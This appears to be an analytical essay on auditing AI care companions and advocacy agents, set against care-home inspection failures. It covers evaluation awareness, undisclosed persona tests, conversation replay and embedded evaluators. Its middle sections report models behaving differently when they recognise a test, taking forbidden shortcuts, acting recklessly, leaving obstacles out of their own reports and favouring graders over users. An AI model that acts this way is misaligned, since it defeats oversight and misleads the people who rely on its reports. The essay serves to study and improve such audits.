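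Closing the hospitals would not remove the need for checks either. Most former patients would move to small homes or supported flats, where one or two staff may be alone with a person who cannot complain. These homes are easier for families to visit but harder for inspectors to observe. The poor results Dutch inspectors reported in 2013 came from care homes rather than hospitals.

A better argument on Flynn's side is that inspection can help keep a bad institution open. NHS commissioners who place a patient 100 miles away want some assurance that the hospital is safe, and a "good" rating provides it. The CQC's rating of Whorlton Hall provided that assurance for 20 months. A regulator that cannot reliably detect abuse in a certain kind of hospital should at least say so when it publishes the rating.

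The two positions are easier to combine than they sound, because the CQC both inspects services and decides which may open. In the three years before Panorama's film, it put seven hospitals for people with learning disabilities or autism into special measures, its regime for failing services, and three of them closed. Under Murphy's recommendation against registering isolated services, the CQC would use the same powers before anybody moved in. The CQC registered Whorlton Hall in September 2013, more than two years after Winterbourne View closed.

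## Auditing AI care agents by documents and announced tests

Some older and disabled people now receive part of their care from AI systems, and social workers use AI to write records about many more. An AI care or advocacy agent is a system that looks after, monitors or speaks for a person who cannot easily judge or correct it. Auditors check AI systems mostly by reading documents written by developers and by running tests that the system might recognize as tests. The documents resemble the declarations that the Healthcare Commission accepted, and the tests resemble announced visits.

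### What people are using in 2026

ElliQ, made by Intuition Robotics, is a widely used companion for older people. It is a talking tabletop robot with a screen that remembers details about its owner and offers virtual trips and online bingo. According to Fortune (2026), older people can get one free through programmes such as New York's Office for the Aging. One owner said he sometimes has to tell it to leave him alone for a while.

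A person with advanced dementia might not be able to correct an AI companion. ElliQ is for older people in general, most of whom can judge it for themselves. But someone may keep a companion for years while their memory fails, perhaps without anyone noticing when they can no longer correct it.

The published evidence about ElliQ comes largely from the programmes that distribute it. The Robot Report said that in New York, where more than 800 people had received one, it reduced loneliness by 95%. BriefGlance's *Washington Taps AI Companion to Bolster At-Home Medicaid Care* says that 95% of users in a Washington State pilot reported feeling less lonely, which could be true even if each person's loneliness fell only slightly. An auditor would need to see the questions and the answers, as the CQC's inspectors should have done with the survey of nine patients at Whorlton Hall.

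Care homes also use acoustic monitoring, in which software monitors sound in bedrooms at night and alerts staff to noises such as a fall. These systems influence which residents staff go to see, so staff may never learn what the software missed.

AI tools that write care notes are more common. The charity CARE's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites research by the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies data and AI, that found 85 local authorities using them in social care. The tools transcribe social workers' conversations with the people they support. In 2025 the institute interviewed 39 social workers and managers at 17 councils in England and Scotland, according to CASCAIDr (2026), a legal advice organisation. Almost all the social workers saw real benefits, but the tools had sometimes put mistaken warnings of suicidal thoughts into official records. Government Technology's *AI transcription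 in social work saving time* adds that councils' evaluations focused on efficiency rather than the effect on people receiving care.

Care records are weaker evidence if one tool drafts all the notes, because their value comes partly from being written by many people. The same mistake may appear in several social workers' records, and an auditor could take the agreement for corroboration.

The tool also affects how a person's words are recorded. At Winterbourne View, staff decided whether a patient's words counted as a complaint. A tool that shortened "he hurt my wrist" to "discussed wrist injury" would similarly remove the accusation before any inspector read the file. Social workers are supposed to catch this, and Information for Practice's *Social workers fully accountable for use of AI tools* (2026) reports that they are fully responsible despite a lack of training and guidance. The institute's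 Imogen Parker argued for regulating and testing the tools in *Scribe and prejudice* (2026).

### Who oversees these systems

In England the CQC regulates organisations that provide care. It can ask how a care home uses software, but it does not approve the software. The medicines regulator, the MHRA, regulates software that counts as a medical device, the Information Commissioner enforces data protection law, and Social Work England regulates individual social workers. An AI companion that a company sells for home use may fall outside the remit of both the CQC and the MHRA.

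EU countries have their own care inspectorates, such as HIQA in Ireland, and national authorities enforce the EU's AI Act. In the United States, the states license most care services, the Food and Drug Administration regulates medical devices, and some states have begun to regulate the largest AI developers.

Each of these bodies is responsible for a narrow part of the problem, as was the case at Winterbourne View. A care regulator could assume that somebody had tested the AI model, while the body overseeing the model's developer could assume that somebody was checking the care.

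### What an auditor can learn from the documents

Four kinds of document matter most for the AI systems behind these services.

| Document | Who writes it | What it mainly contains |
|---|---|---|
| System card | The developer of an AI model | Results of tests on the model, usually from before its release |
| Safety case | The developer or operator | A structured argument that a system is safe for a particular use, with evidence for each step |
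| EU declaration of conformity | The company responsible for a high-risk system | A signed statement that the system meets the AI Act's requirements |
| Illinois audit report | An independent auditor whom the developer pays | Whether the developer complied with the law, including its own safety framework |

A system card contains much more than the "compliance" or "non-compliance" that English hospital boards declared. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.6 includes tests of honesty, users' wellbeing and resistance to misuse. Google published a 14-page model card and a 217-page safety report for Gemini 4 Argon.

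The developer still chooses the tests and the comparisons. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz complained that he could not tell what some of Google's scores meant. He also thought Google had compared Argon with different older models on different measures so that Argon always won, most clearly on sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. Sycophancy is one of the most important things to measure in a companion that talks to lonely people all day.

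A good test result also may not describe the service a resident uses. A care company might build its companion on another firm's model, then add instructions, train it further or accept automatic updates. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, studied how much a model can change with further training. The study trained two small models on medical advice, varying the share that was subtly harmful from none to all of it, and then tested, among other things, whether they refused harmful requests.

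One of the two models reasons step by step before it answers. Its answers looked no worse than those of a model trained on correct advice until 90% of its training advice was harmful. When Kaplan switched the reasoning off, its behaviour worsened steadily as the harmful share rose. Operators sometimes shorten or switch off reasoning to save time and money. Kaplan caused the change deliberately, so the experiment doesn't show how often ordinary updates cause such a change, but it gives auditors a good reason to ask which version and settings residents get.

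A safety case can deal with this because its author has to argue that the system is safe for a particular use. For an AI companion, the main claim might be that it will pass on any report of abuse to somebody outside the home. The author would need evidence that the system recognises such reports, that the alert reaches the right person, and that this person doesn't work for the alleged abuser. An auditor can look for the weakest step and ask for the evidence behind it.

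Safety cases can also become paperwork. An RAF Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing 14 people. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the review of the accident, concluded that the people who prepared the Nimrod's safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe and treated the work as box-ticking.

The EU's declaration of conformity is the one of the four documents that most resembles what hospital boards declared. For most of the high-risk uses listed in the AI Act, the company assesses its own system and keeps the technical file, which includes test reports, in case an authority asks for it. Most of these duties had not taken effect in 2026. The high-risk list includes systems that public authorities use to decide who gets benefits, but may not include a companion that only talks to people. The Act's ban on exploiting people's age or disability to distort their behaviour in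 ways likely to cause significant harm applies to any companion.

The declaration and most of the technical file describe how the company designed and tested the system. The Act also requires high-risk systems to log events automatically while in use. These logs are the closest equivalent to care records, though their usefulness depends on which events the system records.

### What the Illinois audits will cover

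Illinois is the first American state to require independent audits of the largest AI developers. Its governor signed SB 315 in July 2026, and the audits start in 2028, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), by the law firm Cooley, describes the audit requirement as a significant change from self-reported compliance.

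The engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies the audits to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ calculations. These developers must publish a framework for managing "catastrophic risk" and follow it, and the auditor checks each year whether they have.

The auditor gets all the material reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The developer chooses and pays the auditor but may not make payment depend on the result, and neither may have a financial interest in the other. The developer may restrict note-taking and copying. The auditor must describe the methods used and the kind of information reviewed. The same rule would have been useful at Stafford, which assessors passed based on about 24 documents.

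An auditor could apparently meet these requirements without using the model. Auditors mainly have to check whether the developer did what it promised in its framework, so they will mostly look at policies, internal controls and test records. These can still reveal that a developer skipped a test or misreported its result.

The law was not designed to protect individual people in care. It defines a catastrophic risk as one involving more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. Winterbourne View had 24 beds, so even harm to every patient at once would not have met the casualty threshold. MS Law Group notes that the law regulates how companies build and govern the most powerful systems, not how businesses use them downstream. A care company whose AI companion runs on an audited model could truthfully mention the audit in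 its brochure, and a family might easily assume the audit covered the companion.

### Can a model tell that it is in a test?

An AI model gets no notice of a test, but it may detect one from signs such as invented data that don't quite fit together. Researchers call this ability "evaluation awareness". It creates the same problem as an announced visit, because the model may behave differently when it knows it is being tested.

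In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best model scored 0.83 and a group of people scored 0.92. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) credits that study with introducing the term "evaluation awareness".

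Evaluation awareness can increase during training. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, studied this with OpenAI in September 2025. In one experimental training run, the share of tests in which the model's written reasoning mentioned being evaluated rose from 2% to 20.6%.

Developers reported more evaluation awareness in 2026. Anthropic said Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models had. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a different measure for Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic used tools that read the model's internal activity to judge whether awareness of a test had shaped a choice the model made. It judged that this had happened in 43% of test transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with between 32% and 36% for three earlier models. OpenAI also reported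 more signs of evaluation awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra.

An auditor can't conclude that a model hasn't recognized a test just because it never mentions one. Heidari and colleagues examined six openly available models and found in each a pattern of internal activity that distinguished test prompts from real ones better than chance. But at least 93.9% of each model's responses contained no sign of awareness, and the internal pattern hardly predicted which responses did. The two sets of prompts also differed in topic and style, so the pattern may partly reflect those differences.

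To try to make its tests more realistic, the UK's AI Security Institute took coding tasks from its own staff's use of an AI assistant and reran them in a simulation (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*). It then showed models a real session and a simulated one and asked which was the test. The best model was right 62% of the time, and most did worse than chance.

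They had less success with the scenarios that mattered most, which gave a model a chance to sabotage safety research. They found no sabotage, but the models could tell these scenarios from ordinary work. Claude Sonnet 4.5 raised the possibility of a test in 26.5% of cases without step-by-step reasoning and 36.3% with it. A preview of the newer Claude Opus 4.5 did so in 12.7% and 17.1%, respectively.

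Tests of care agents will probably have the same difficulty. A simulated chat about lunch may pass for a real one, but a resident who tells a companion that the night nurse hits her could sound like a test even when she is real. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that, in an OpenAI study of coding work, models mentioned being evaluated in 4.6% to 23.5% of real cases. A care agent that made this mistake might treat a true report of abuse as part of a test, leaving the resident no better off than the patients whom staff at Winterbourne View disbelieved for other reasons.

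### Does behaviour change during tests?

A model may recognise a test and still behave as it otherwise would. The evidence on whether recognition changes behaviour is mixed.

In the OpenAI study, *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) tested whether six models heeded warnings they came across while working, then compared the results with similar situations in anonymised records of real use. According to Infobae, all six did worse in the test than in real use, by between 10.2 and 37.4 percentage points. An inspector would not expect this, since care staff usually try to do better when someone is watching.

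The explanation seems to be what the models thought the test was about. They succeeded 61.3% of the time when their reasoning identified the real aim, but only 22.8% of the time when they thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions. Hsu and Arnesen then found in an experiment that telling the models only that they were in a test made no significant difference, but telling them the right or wrong aim moved the results substantially in opposite directions. The test cases and real cases matched only roughly, and all the models came from one company.

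Other results are closer to the inspector's usual fear, that behaviour improves when a test is expected. In the Apollo and OpenAI study, awareness of a test made models less likely to act covertly. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), an outside test of Anthropic's models, found that Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the instructions said the task was part of a benchmark. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the figures were 57% and 53%. The author calls the work very tentative, and these numbers come from a single task. If they hold up, a finding about one version may not apply to the next.

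Researchers have also suppressed the internal activity that goes with recognising a test, to see whether models behave worse. Anthropic found that this made Claude Sonnet 4.5 more likely to misbehave in some cases, according to *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026). Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated modestly more with harmful instructions, and the effects elsewhere were limited. Anthropic suggests an innocent explanation in its card, which Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude Opus 4.6*. The model may ask whether a request is a test as part of spotting misuse, in which case it would also ask this with real users.

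Experiments that suppress the parts of a model linked to recognising tests may overstate how much its good behaviour depends on recognising them. In *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*, Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) suppressed the parts of a model that were most active when its reasoning mentioned a test. The model then refused fewer harmful requests, even in cases where it had not mentioned a test. The loss of these mentions explained only 4–10% of the drop in refusals. Some of the suppressed parts also helped to produce refusals, and when the researchers preserved that function, about half of the lost refusals returned.

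Evaluation awareness can make a test score too high or too low, so an auditor can't allow for it by marking every score down. Knowing the size and direction of the error for the model in question would be more useful, but cheema argues that Anthropic's card for Mythos 5.2 gives little information about either. Heidari and colleagues report that an outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on one model because the model mentioned being tested so often.

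AI agents are also easier to test repeatedly than care staff. An inspector could hardly ask staff to restrain a patient 500 times to see how often they did it badly, but an auditor can repeat a simulated conversation as often as the budget allows without hurting anyone. However, a longer test gives less reassurance than a longer visit, because a model doesn't get tired as care staff do.

### What an honest developer can add

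Repeated testing matters most for rare failures. Suppose a companion gives dangerous advice once in every 1,000 exchanges. An auditor who tried 200 exchanges would have about an 18% chance of seeing this, while a developer that ran 10,000 would almost certainly see it and could report how often it happened. People in the Washington pilot spoke to ElliQ about 60 times a day. At that rate, someone using the companion in this example would get dangerous advice about once every 17 days.

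Documents can also show why a system behaves as it does. Berlinger et al. (2026) analysed papers that the team developing the companion robot ElliQ had written or used. The papers recorded the team's decisions about the robot's character, including how to avoid making users too dependent on it. A visitor who spent an afternoon watching a woman chat happily with her robot could not tell whether it was replacing her friends. An auditor who knew that the designers had worried about this could ask how they measured it, and whether she saw fewer people than a year earlier.

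When Anthropic examined Claude Mythos 5, it found that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal. It also found that the model's internal activity indicated awareness that these actions were transgressive, which people without access to that activity could not have established from the model's answers.

The most useful parts of a developer's documents are probably the admissions, because a developer has little reason to invent them. Even Castlebeck disclosed in 2008 that Winterbourne View had no registered manager. Similarly, OpenAI disclosed in the card for its GPT-6.2 models, which Mowshowitz discusses in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, that they were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their own work. If a care company used one of these models to write up its residents' days, an auditor who had read the card would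 know to check whether the notes left out problems.

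## Auditing AI care agents by undisclosed tests and real conversations

Testers can find out how an AI companion treats a confused resident at three in the morning by opening an account and posing as such a resident, without telling the company. Auditors can also read what the companion said to real people, or send those people's messages to a new version and read its answers.

### Pretending to be a vulnerable user

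An undisclosed test usually goes like this:

1. Testers choose a kind of person the system might harm and invent one, with an age, a state of health and some worries.
2. Someone who knows such people checks that the character is believable.
3. The testers open an ordinary account for the character.
4. They hold conversations, with some of the messages written in advance so that they can repeat them.
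5. They score the replies by rules fixed beforehand.

The best-known recent examples concern teenagers. For *Fake friend* (2025), the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, created ChatGPT accounts for three fictional 13-year-olds, one each for mental health, eating disorders and substance abuse. Its researchers recorded conversations of up to two hours, guided by 20 prepared prompts for each account. Vilcarino (2025) reported in Education Week that the study produced 1,200 responses, more than half of them harmful. That is an average of 20 responses to each of the 60 prompts.

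Associated Press journalists also read more than three hours of the conversations for *Study says ChatGPT giving teens dangerous advice on drugs, alcohol and suicide* (2025). ChatGPT typically warned the supposed teenager against something risky, then gave detailed, personalised plans for doing it. A scorer who looked only for a warning would have passed many of these replies, much as assessors in England passed hospitals that had the right policy.

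The researchers picked dangerous subjects, so their finding that half of ChatGPT's answers were harmful may not hold for what real teenagers asked. This kind of test can show what a system will do if somebody raises a subject, but not how often anyone does. The results also apply only to the version they tested, which dates from the summer of 2025.

Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that rates media for families, assessed ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI using teenage test accounts. The chatbots missed warning signs of several conditions, including anxiety, eating disorders and psychosis, although their makers had improved how they responded to talk of suicide. The companies may have worked hardest on the danger that drew the most criticism. In a separate assessment, Common Sense Media found that Meta AI's safety systems regularly failed when teenagers were in crisis.

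These tests are more useful because parents often can't report problems. Torney (2025) told a US Senate committee in *Testimony of Robbie Torney* that about seven in ten teenagers used AI chatbots, but only 37% of parents knew their child did.

Testers can also have another AI model play the user, which makes long conversations much cheaper. *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2026) describes this method for companion apps such as Replika. The researchers chose five kinds of high-risk user, including people with eating disorders, and wrote a description of each, which experts checked. They also gave the AI models playing these users short standard questionnaires to see whether they answered as such a person would.

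Published tests with older characters, or characters with dementia or a learning disability, are hard to find, and such tests would be harder to do well. A model playing a woman with dementia may be far too articulate, and not repeat itself, lose words or talk about her dead husband as if he were in the next room. Testers would do better to start from recordings of people who had agreed to this use.

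Suppose testers invent Arthur, who is 86, has dementia and lives in a care home where a night worker hits him. He could tell his companion about it in several ways:

- He says that the man at night hits him.
- He says that the man at night is rough.
- He says that he doesn't want it to get dark.
- He asks again and again whether his door locks.

The testers could hold each conversation 100 times and count how often the companion asked a follow-up question or alerted somebody. A companion might usually do so after the plain accusation but almost never in the other conversations. Its maker could then truthfully report that it recognises reports of abuse, although someone like Arthur may seldom report abuse so plainly.

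Nobody could have tested Winterbourne View in this way, because a regulator can't have an inspector detained and restrained. Arthur can't be hurt, but he is a new customer, while a real resident may have talked to the same companion for two years. If the companion remembers what people tell it, testers have to keep his account going for months before his conversations resemble a long-term resident's. They also need to make sure his accusation doesn't start an investigation of a real care worker. The local safeguarding team could hold a list of test accounts, kept secret from the company, so that it knows which alerts to ignore.

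### Replaying real conversations

With real conversations, auditors don't have to invent a believable user. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) describe using such conversations at OpenAI to predict how new models would behave.

1. They took a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations, after software had removed names and other identifying details.
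2. They cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages and had the new model write the next reply.
3. Software searched the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody had seen before.
4. Another model counted how often each known kind occurred, which gave a forecast for the new model.
5. After the release, they counted again in real use and compared the result with the forecast.

Researchers analysed about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. The model being tested had few clues that it was in a test, since the messages came from real people. When the researchers asked a model to identify which conversations were tests, it labelled at least 98.9% of those from conventional tests as tests, but only about 5% of those from real use. The share for replayed conversations was much closer to that for real use.

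When the frequency of a kind of forbidden content changed by at least half, replay correctly predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time, compared with 54% for tests built from prompts that earlier models had handled badly. But overall, replay did about as well as assuming that a new model would misbehave as often as the last one, because many of the rates hardly changed. Replay was better mainly where the rates had changed, which is when an auditor most needs it.

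Replay's largest error for GPT-5.4 concerned calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser to do sums while behaving as if it had searched for something. Replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real figure was 35.2. Williams and colleagues traced most of their largest errors to differences between the replay system and the real one. An auditor of a bedside companion would have more differences to account for, because the companion's answers may depend on its memory of the person, the care company's instructions and how well its microphone picked up speech.

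The researchers also excluded from the replayed conversations those of anyone who had not let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and all traffic from other companies' products that run on OpenAI's models. A care company that built its companion on one of these models could not rely on the results, and would need to replay its own residents' conversations.

Their replay method also covers only one reply at a time. In early experiments they saw little benefit from simulating several turns, but they were looking for things like forbidden content, which a single reply can contain. An AI companion that gradually persuades a lonely man to stop seeing his friends might do it without one objectionable sentence. To detect that, an auditor has to read months of one person's conversations in order.

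Outsiders can replay public conversations instead. Williams and colleagues tried this with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, whose users got free access to ChatGPT in 2023 and 2024 and agreed to have their conversations published. The forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for OpenAI's recent data. That is a respectable result for free data, but people who signed up for a research project are unlikely to resemble care home residents. A public collection of conversations with people who have dementia would be more useful, but publishing one would be very hard to justify.

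### How many conversations, and whose?

An auditor with access to a company's log can read a random sample of its conversations. If a share q of the conversations are harmful, the chance of finding at least one in a sample of n is 1 − (1 − q)^n, the formula used earlier for repeated visits.

Suppose one in 500 of an AI companion's conversations is harmful (q = 0.002). A reviewer then needs to read about 1,500 conversations for a 95% chance of seeing a harmful one. A reviewer who recognises only half of the harmful conversations spots about one in every 1,000, so they need to read about 3,000 for the same chance.

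An audit that found no harmful conversations would be only modest reassurance. If each of the 10,000 people has one conversation a day and one in 500 conversations is harmful, 20 harmful conversations happen every day, yet about one audit in 20 of this size would find none.

The calculation changes if the harm falls on a few people. Suppose only ten of the 10,000 users are harmed, and half of their conversations are harmful. An auditor who reads every conversation of 100 randomly chosen users has only about a 10% chance of including any of the ten, however many conversations those 100 users had.

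| What the auditor reads | Total conversations | Chance of finding harm |
|---|---|---|
| 15 conversations from each of 100 people | 1,500 | About 10% |
| One conversation from each of 1,500 people | 1,500 | About 54% |
| 15 conversations from each of 2,600 people | 39,000 | About 95% |

For the same amount of reading, sampling many people is much better than reading a lot from a few. But one conversation from each person won't reveal harm that builds up slowly, so an auditor might read a little from thousands of people and a great deal from a few dozen.

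The ten people are unlikely to be a random selection. They may have slurred speech that the software mishears, or live in a home where somebody is hurting them. An auditor could use software to pick out conversations that mention pain, fear or a member of staff, and read more of those. Williams and colleagues suggest similar sampling to find rare failures, then correcting the results because the sample includes more of the conversations where harm was likely.

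The correction is to weight each group's rate of harm by its share of all conversations. Suppose software flags 1% of conversations. Reviewers read 1,000 flagged conversations and find 100 harmful ones (10%), then read 1,000 others and find one (0.1%). The estimated overall rate is 0.01 × 10% + 0.99 × 0.1%, or about 0.2%, which is one in 500 again. By this estimate, about half of the harmful conversations are ones the software did not flag. The estimate for unflagged conversations rests on a single harmful one and could easily be several times too high or too low, but an auditor who read only flagged conversations could not estimate that harm at all.

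### Analysing logs without reading them

Companies can study conversations without having people read most of them. In Clio, a method Anthropic published in 2024, a model summarises each conversation without private details, software groups similar summaries, and analysts see descriptions of the groups. Clio drops groups that contain too few people, because a description of a very small group could identify somebody.

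This works well for common problems. If 300 people ask a companion whether to skip their tablets, analysts will see a group about skipping tablets without needing to know who anyone is. It works badly for the ten people in the example, whose conversations may be too few or too different from each other to form a group. The rule that protects their privacy may also hide what is happening to them. An auditor who uses this kind of analysis should therefore find out which conversations it dropped and arrange for a few authorised people to read a sample of them.

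So far the companies have mostly studied their own logs. Williams and colleagues worked for OpenAI and used the company's own models to judge its models. Their study is better than an ordinary self-assessment because they committed to their forecasts for GPT-5.4 before looking at the real results and published the failures along with the successes. No outsider seems to have published an audit of a care companion based on its real conversations.

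### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026 the head of Anthropic proposed placing outside evaluators in the companies that build the most advanced AI models. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that they should have lasting access like an employee's, so that they could check whether a company kept its safety commitments. He compared them with the supervisors whom bank regulators sometimes place in banks. According to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026), the evaluators would have desks, badges and company laptops, and Anthropic could not remove a finding merely because it was unfavourable.

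Anyone who had read a hospital's declaration would have recognised Dario Amodei's reasons. *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) quotes him admitting that Anthropic's reports run to hundreds of pages but "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit".

In October, six staff of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, started work inside Anthropic. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that they can publish without the company's approval, subject to limited redactions. METR is the only evaluator with this much freedom. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic has two lower levels of access, and that evaluators at the lowest level need the company's permission to publish.

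OpenAI had promised to match this, but the pilots it announced in November with four organisations were narrower. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes one of them, a six-week pilot in which OpenAI approves the staff who take part and decides whether to grant their requests for more access. Transluce takes no payment and will publish a list of what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

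Assessors' access to staff has been the most disputed part. The AI safety researcher Sydney Von Arx told Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo Research, one of the four, its evaluators must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. Even so, an employee in Terry Bryan's position would have to accept that the company will learn of the conversation before it properly begins.

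Evaluators also depend on the companies for work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Anthropic pays the consultancy Accenture to evaluate it and also runs a joint business group with Accenture. In November, Amodei (2026) proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the law require embedded evaluators. This could reduce their dependence if the law also specified who chose and paid them.

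None of this yet helps a care home resident much. The OpenAI pilots concern matters such as whether models deceive or secretly work against their developers, and none of the published plans mentions reading conversations with the public. Anthropic can remove customer data, among other things, from METR's reports, and Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* reports that staff may not share users' data with METR at all. That protects users' privacy, but it leaves the evaluators without the evidence an auditor of an AI companion would want most.

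The arrangement could still work at a care technology company. Two evaluators based there could draw their own sample from the full log, trace some alerts from what the resident said to what staff did, and ask complaints staff what worries them. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that many risks depend as much on the procedures around a model as on the model. For a companion, the procedure that matters is what happens after it sends an alert, and a tester with a fictional account can see only what the companion does.

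### How this compares with inspecting a care home

An auditor of an AI agent has some advantages that the CQC's inspectors would have envied.

| | Care home | AI care agent |
|---|---|---|
| Record of what happened | Staff write it afterwards and choose what to include | The system can save every word as it happens |
| Who holds the record | The provider | The company |
| What one observation says about others | Little, because each worker and shift is different | A lot, if every copy uses the same version and settings |
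| Repeating a situation | Impossible | Easy, from the same starting point |
| How care changes | Gradually, as staff and managers leave | Overnight, with an update |

At Winterbourne View, one nurse's kindness was no evidence of how support workers behaved on another shift. Copies of the same AI model have much more in common, so an auditor who finds a fault in one home has good reason to look for it in every home that uses the model. This similarity helps auditors, but it also means that one bad update could affect 10,000 residents at once. An update can also make an audit out of date within a day. A company could keep a copy of each version with its settings, rerun the same test conversations before every update, and tell the auditor about any large change.

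The complete record is less of an advantage if the company can edit it. Auditors can use the undisclosed accounts to check whether it has. The testers have their own copies of Arthur's conversations, so they can ask for the log and see whether any are missing. If a company had deleted a random tenth of its conversations, 30 test conversations would have about a 96% chance of revealing it. A company that deleted only the conversations that went wrong would be harder to catch, so some of the tests should include a serious complaint.

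A transcript also leaves a lot out. "I'm all right, dear" might come from a contented woman or from one who has given up, and the log may not include her tone of voice or how long she took to answer. It also omits any needs she didn't mention. Someone who stops talking to the companion disappears from the log, so a random sample of conversations can't include them. Auditors should therefore sample from the list of everyone who has the companion, including people who haven't spoken to it for a month, and visit some of them. They could use structured observation, as care inspectors do, to record whether a resident seems happier while talking to it and whether staff have started leaving her alone with it for longer.

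### Whose side is an AI advocate on?

Some AI agents may speak for people, for example by helping a disabled man object to a council's decision about his care. If the council pays for the agent, the council might prefer one that argues less effectively. At Winterbourne View, the hospital controlled which patients could see an advocate, and whoever pays for an AI advocate can similarly limit its help by changing its instructions.

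Ordinary conversations reveal little about an agent's loyalty, because the person it helps and whoever pays for it usually want the same thing. An auditor has to look at cases where they want different things. One way is to write two versions of each case that differ only in who pays for the agent. For example, a woman wants to move to a care home that is near her daughter but costs more than the one the council suggests. In one version the agent's instructions say that the council pays for the agent, and in the other that a charity does.

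Suppose the auditor runs 200 such pairs, and the agent gives the same advice both times in 150 of them. In 40 it recommends the cheaper home only when the council is paying, and in 10 only when the charity is paying. If the payer made no difference, the 50 pairs with different advice should split about evenly. A split as uneven as 40 to 10 would occur by chance in fewer than one in 10,000 such audits.

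This test can miss bias in the options the agent is given. If the council gave the agent a list containing only cheap homes, the agent would recommend a cheap home whoever was paying, and so would look impartial. The auditor also needs to read the agent's instructions, see which options and records it can use, and compare its advice with that of an independent human advocate who knows the case.

The bias might also come from training. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) refers to work with OpenAI showing that models can increasingly favour their graders' preferences over users' instructions during training. If a company scored its advocacy agent on how quickly it closed cases, the agent could learn to talk people out of appealing, even if nobody had asked for that.

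Auditors could look for this in real cases by comparing the complaints people made in conversation with what the agent sent to the council, and counting how often it left out or softened an accusation. The most useful check would be to compare complaints about the payer with complaints about anybody else. If the agent passed on 90% of complaints about bus services and 50% of complaints about the council's own staff, the council would need to explain the difference, although complaints about staff might also be harder to understand.

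An advocate can be loyal without doing whatever the person says. A woman with dementia may ask to go home to a house that was sold ten years ago. A good human advocate would try to find out what she missed about the house and argue for that, rather than just forwarding the request or ignoring it. An auditor can't score this by checking whether the agent obeyed, so people who know her have to judge whether it represented her well, and they will sometimes disagree.

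### Consent and privacy

The objections to undisclosed tests are easier to answer than the objections to auditing real conversations. Undisclosed tests deceive the company and may break its terms of use, and the company could close the testers' accounts. But testers who behave like ordinary customers do the company little harm, and a regulator could get legal permission, as it would need to for an undercover inspector. A stronger objection is that staff who answer a false alert at night are not available to real residents. Testers should keep such alerts few, or send them to a member of the safeguarding team who is expecting them.

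Reading real conversations is much more intrusive than running undisclosed tests. People may tell an AI companion things they would not tell their children, and many who rely on one cannot meaningfully agree to let strangers read what they said. People might also confide less if they knew somebody could be reading, and so lose much of the benefit. Relatives and care workers whose words the microphone picked up have not agreed either.

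Auditors could avoid much of this by using only the conversations of people who consent. WildChat's contributors all consented, and OpenAI's replay study included only people who had allowed the use of their data. In care, this would exclude many of the people an audit is meant to protect, and the audit would mostly describe how the companion treats people who can judge it for themselves.

It would be better to ask people when they first get a companion, while many of them can still decide, whether auditors may read their conversations later and who should speak for them if they lose the ability to decide. For those who never could decide, auditors could follow the procedure English law already has for medical and social research, which requires researchers to consult someone who cares about the person and is not paid to do so. But a regulator investigating a specific warning should be able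 to read the conversations even if the person consulted refuses, because that person may be the one under suspicion, such as a son who is stealing from his mother.

Reading real conversations with a care agent is easier to justify than putting hidden cameras in care homes, because the conversations are already recorded. The company has the recordings, and its engineers may be using them to improve the product. An auditor who reads a small sample under strict rules intrudes further on people's privacy, but much less than a camera would.

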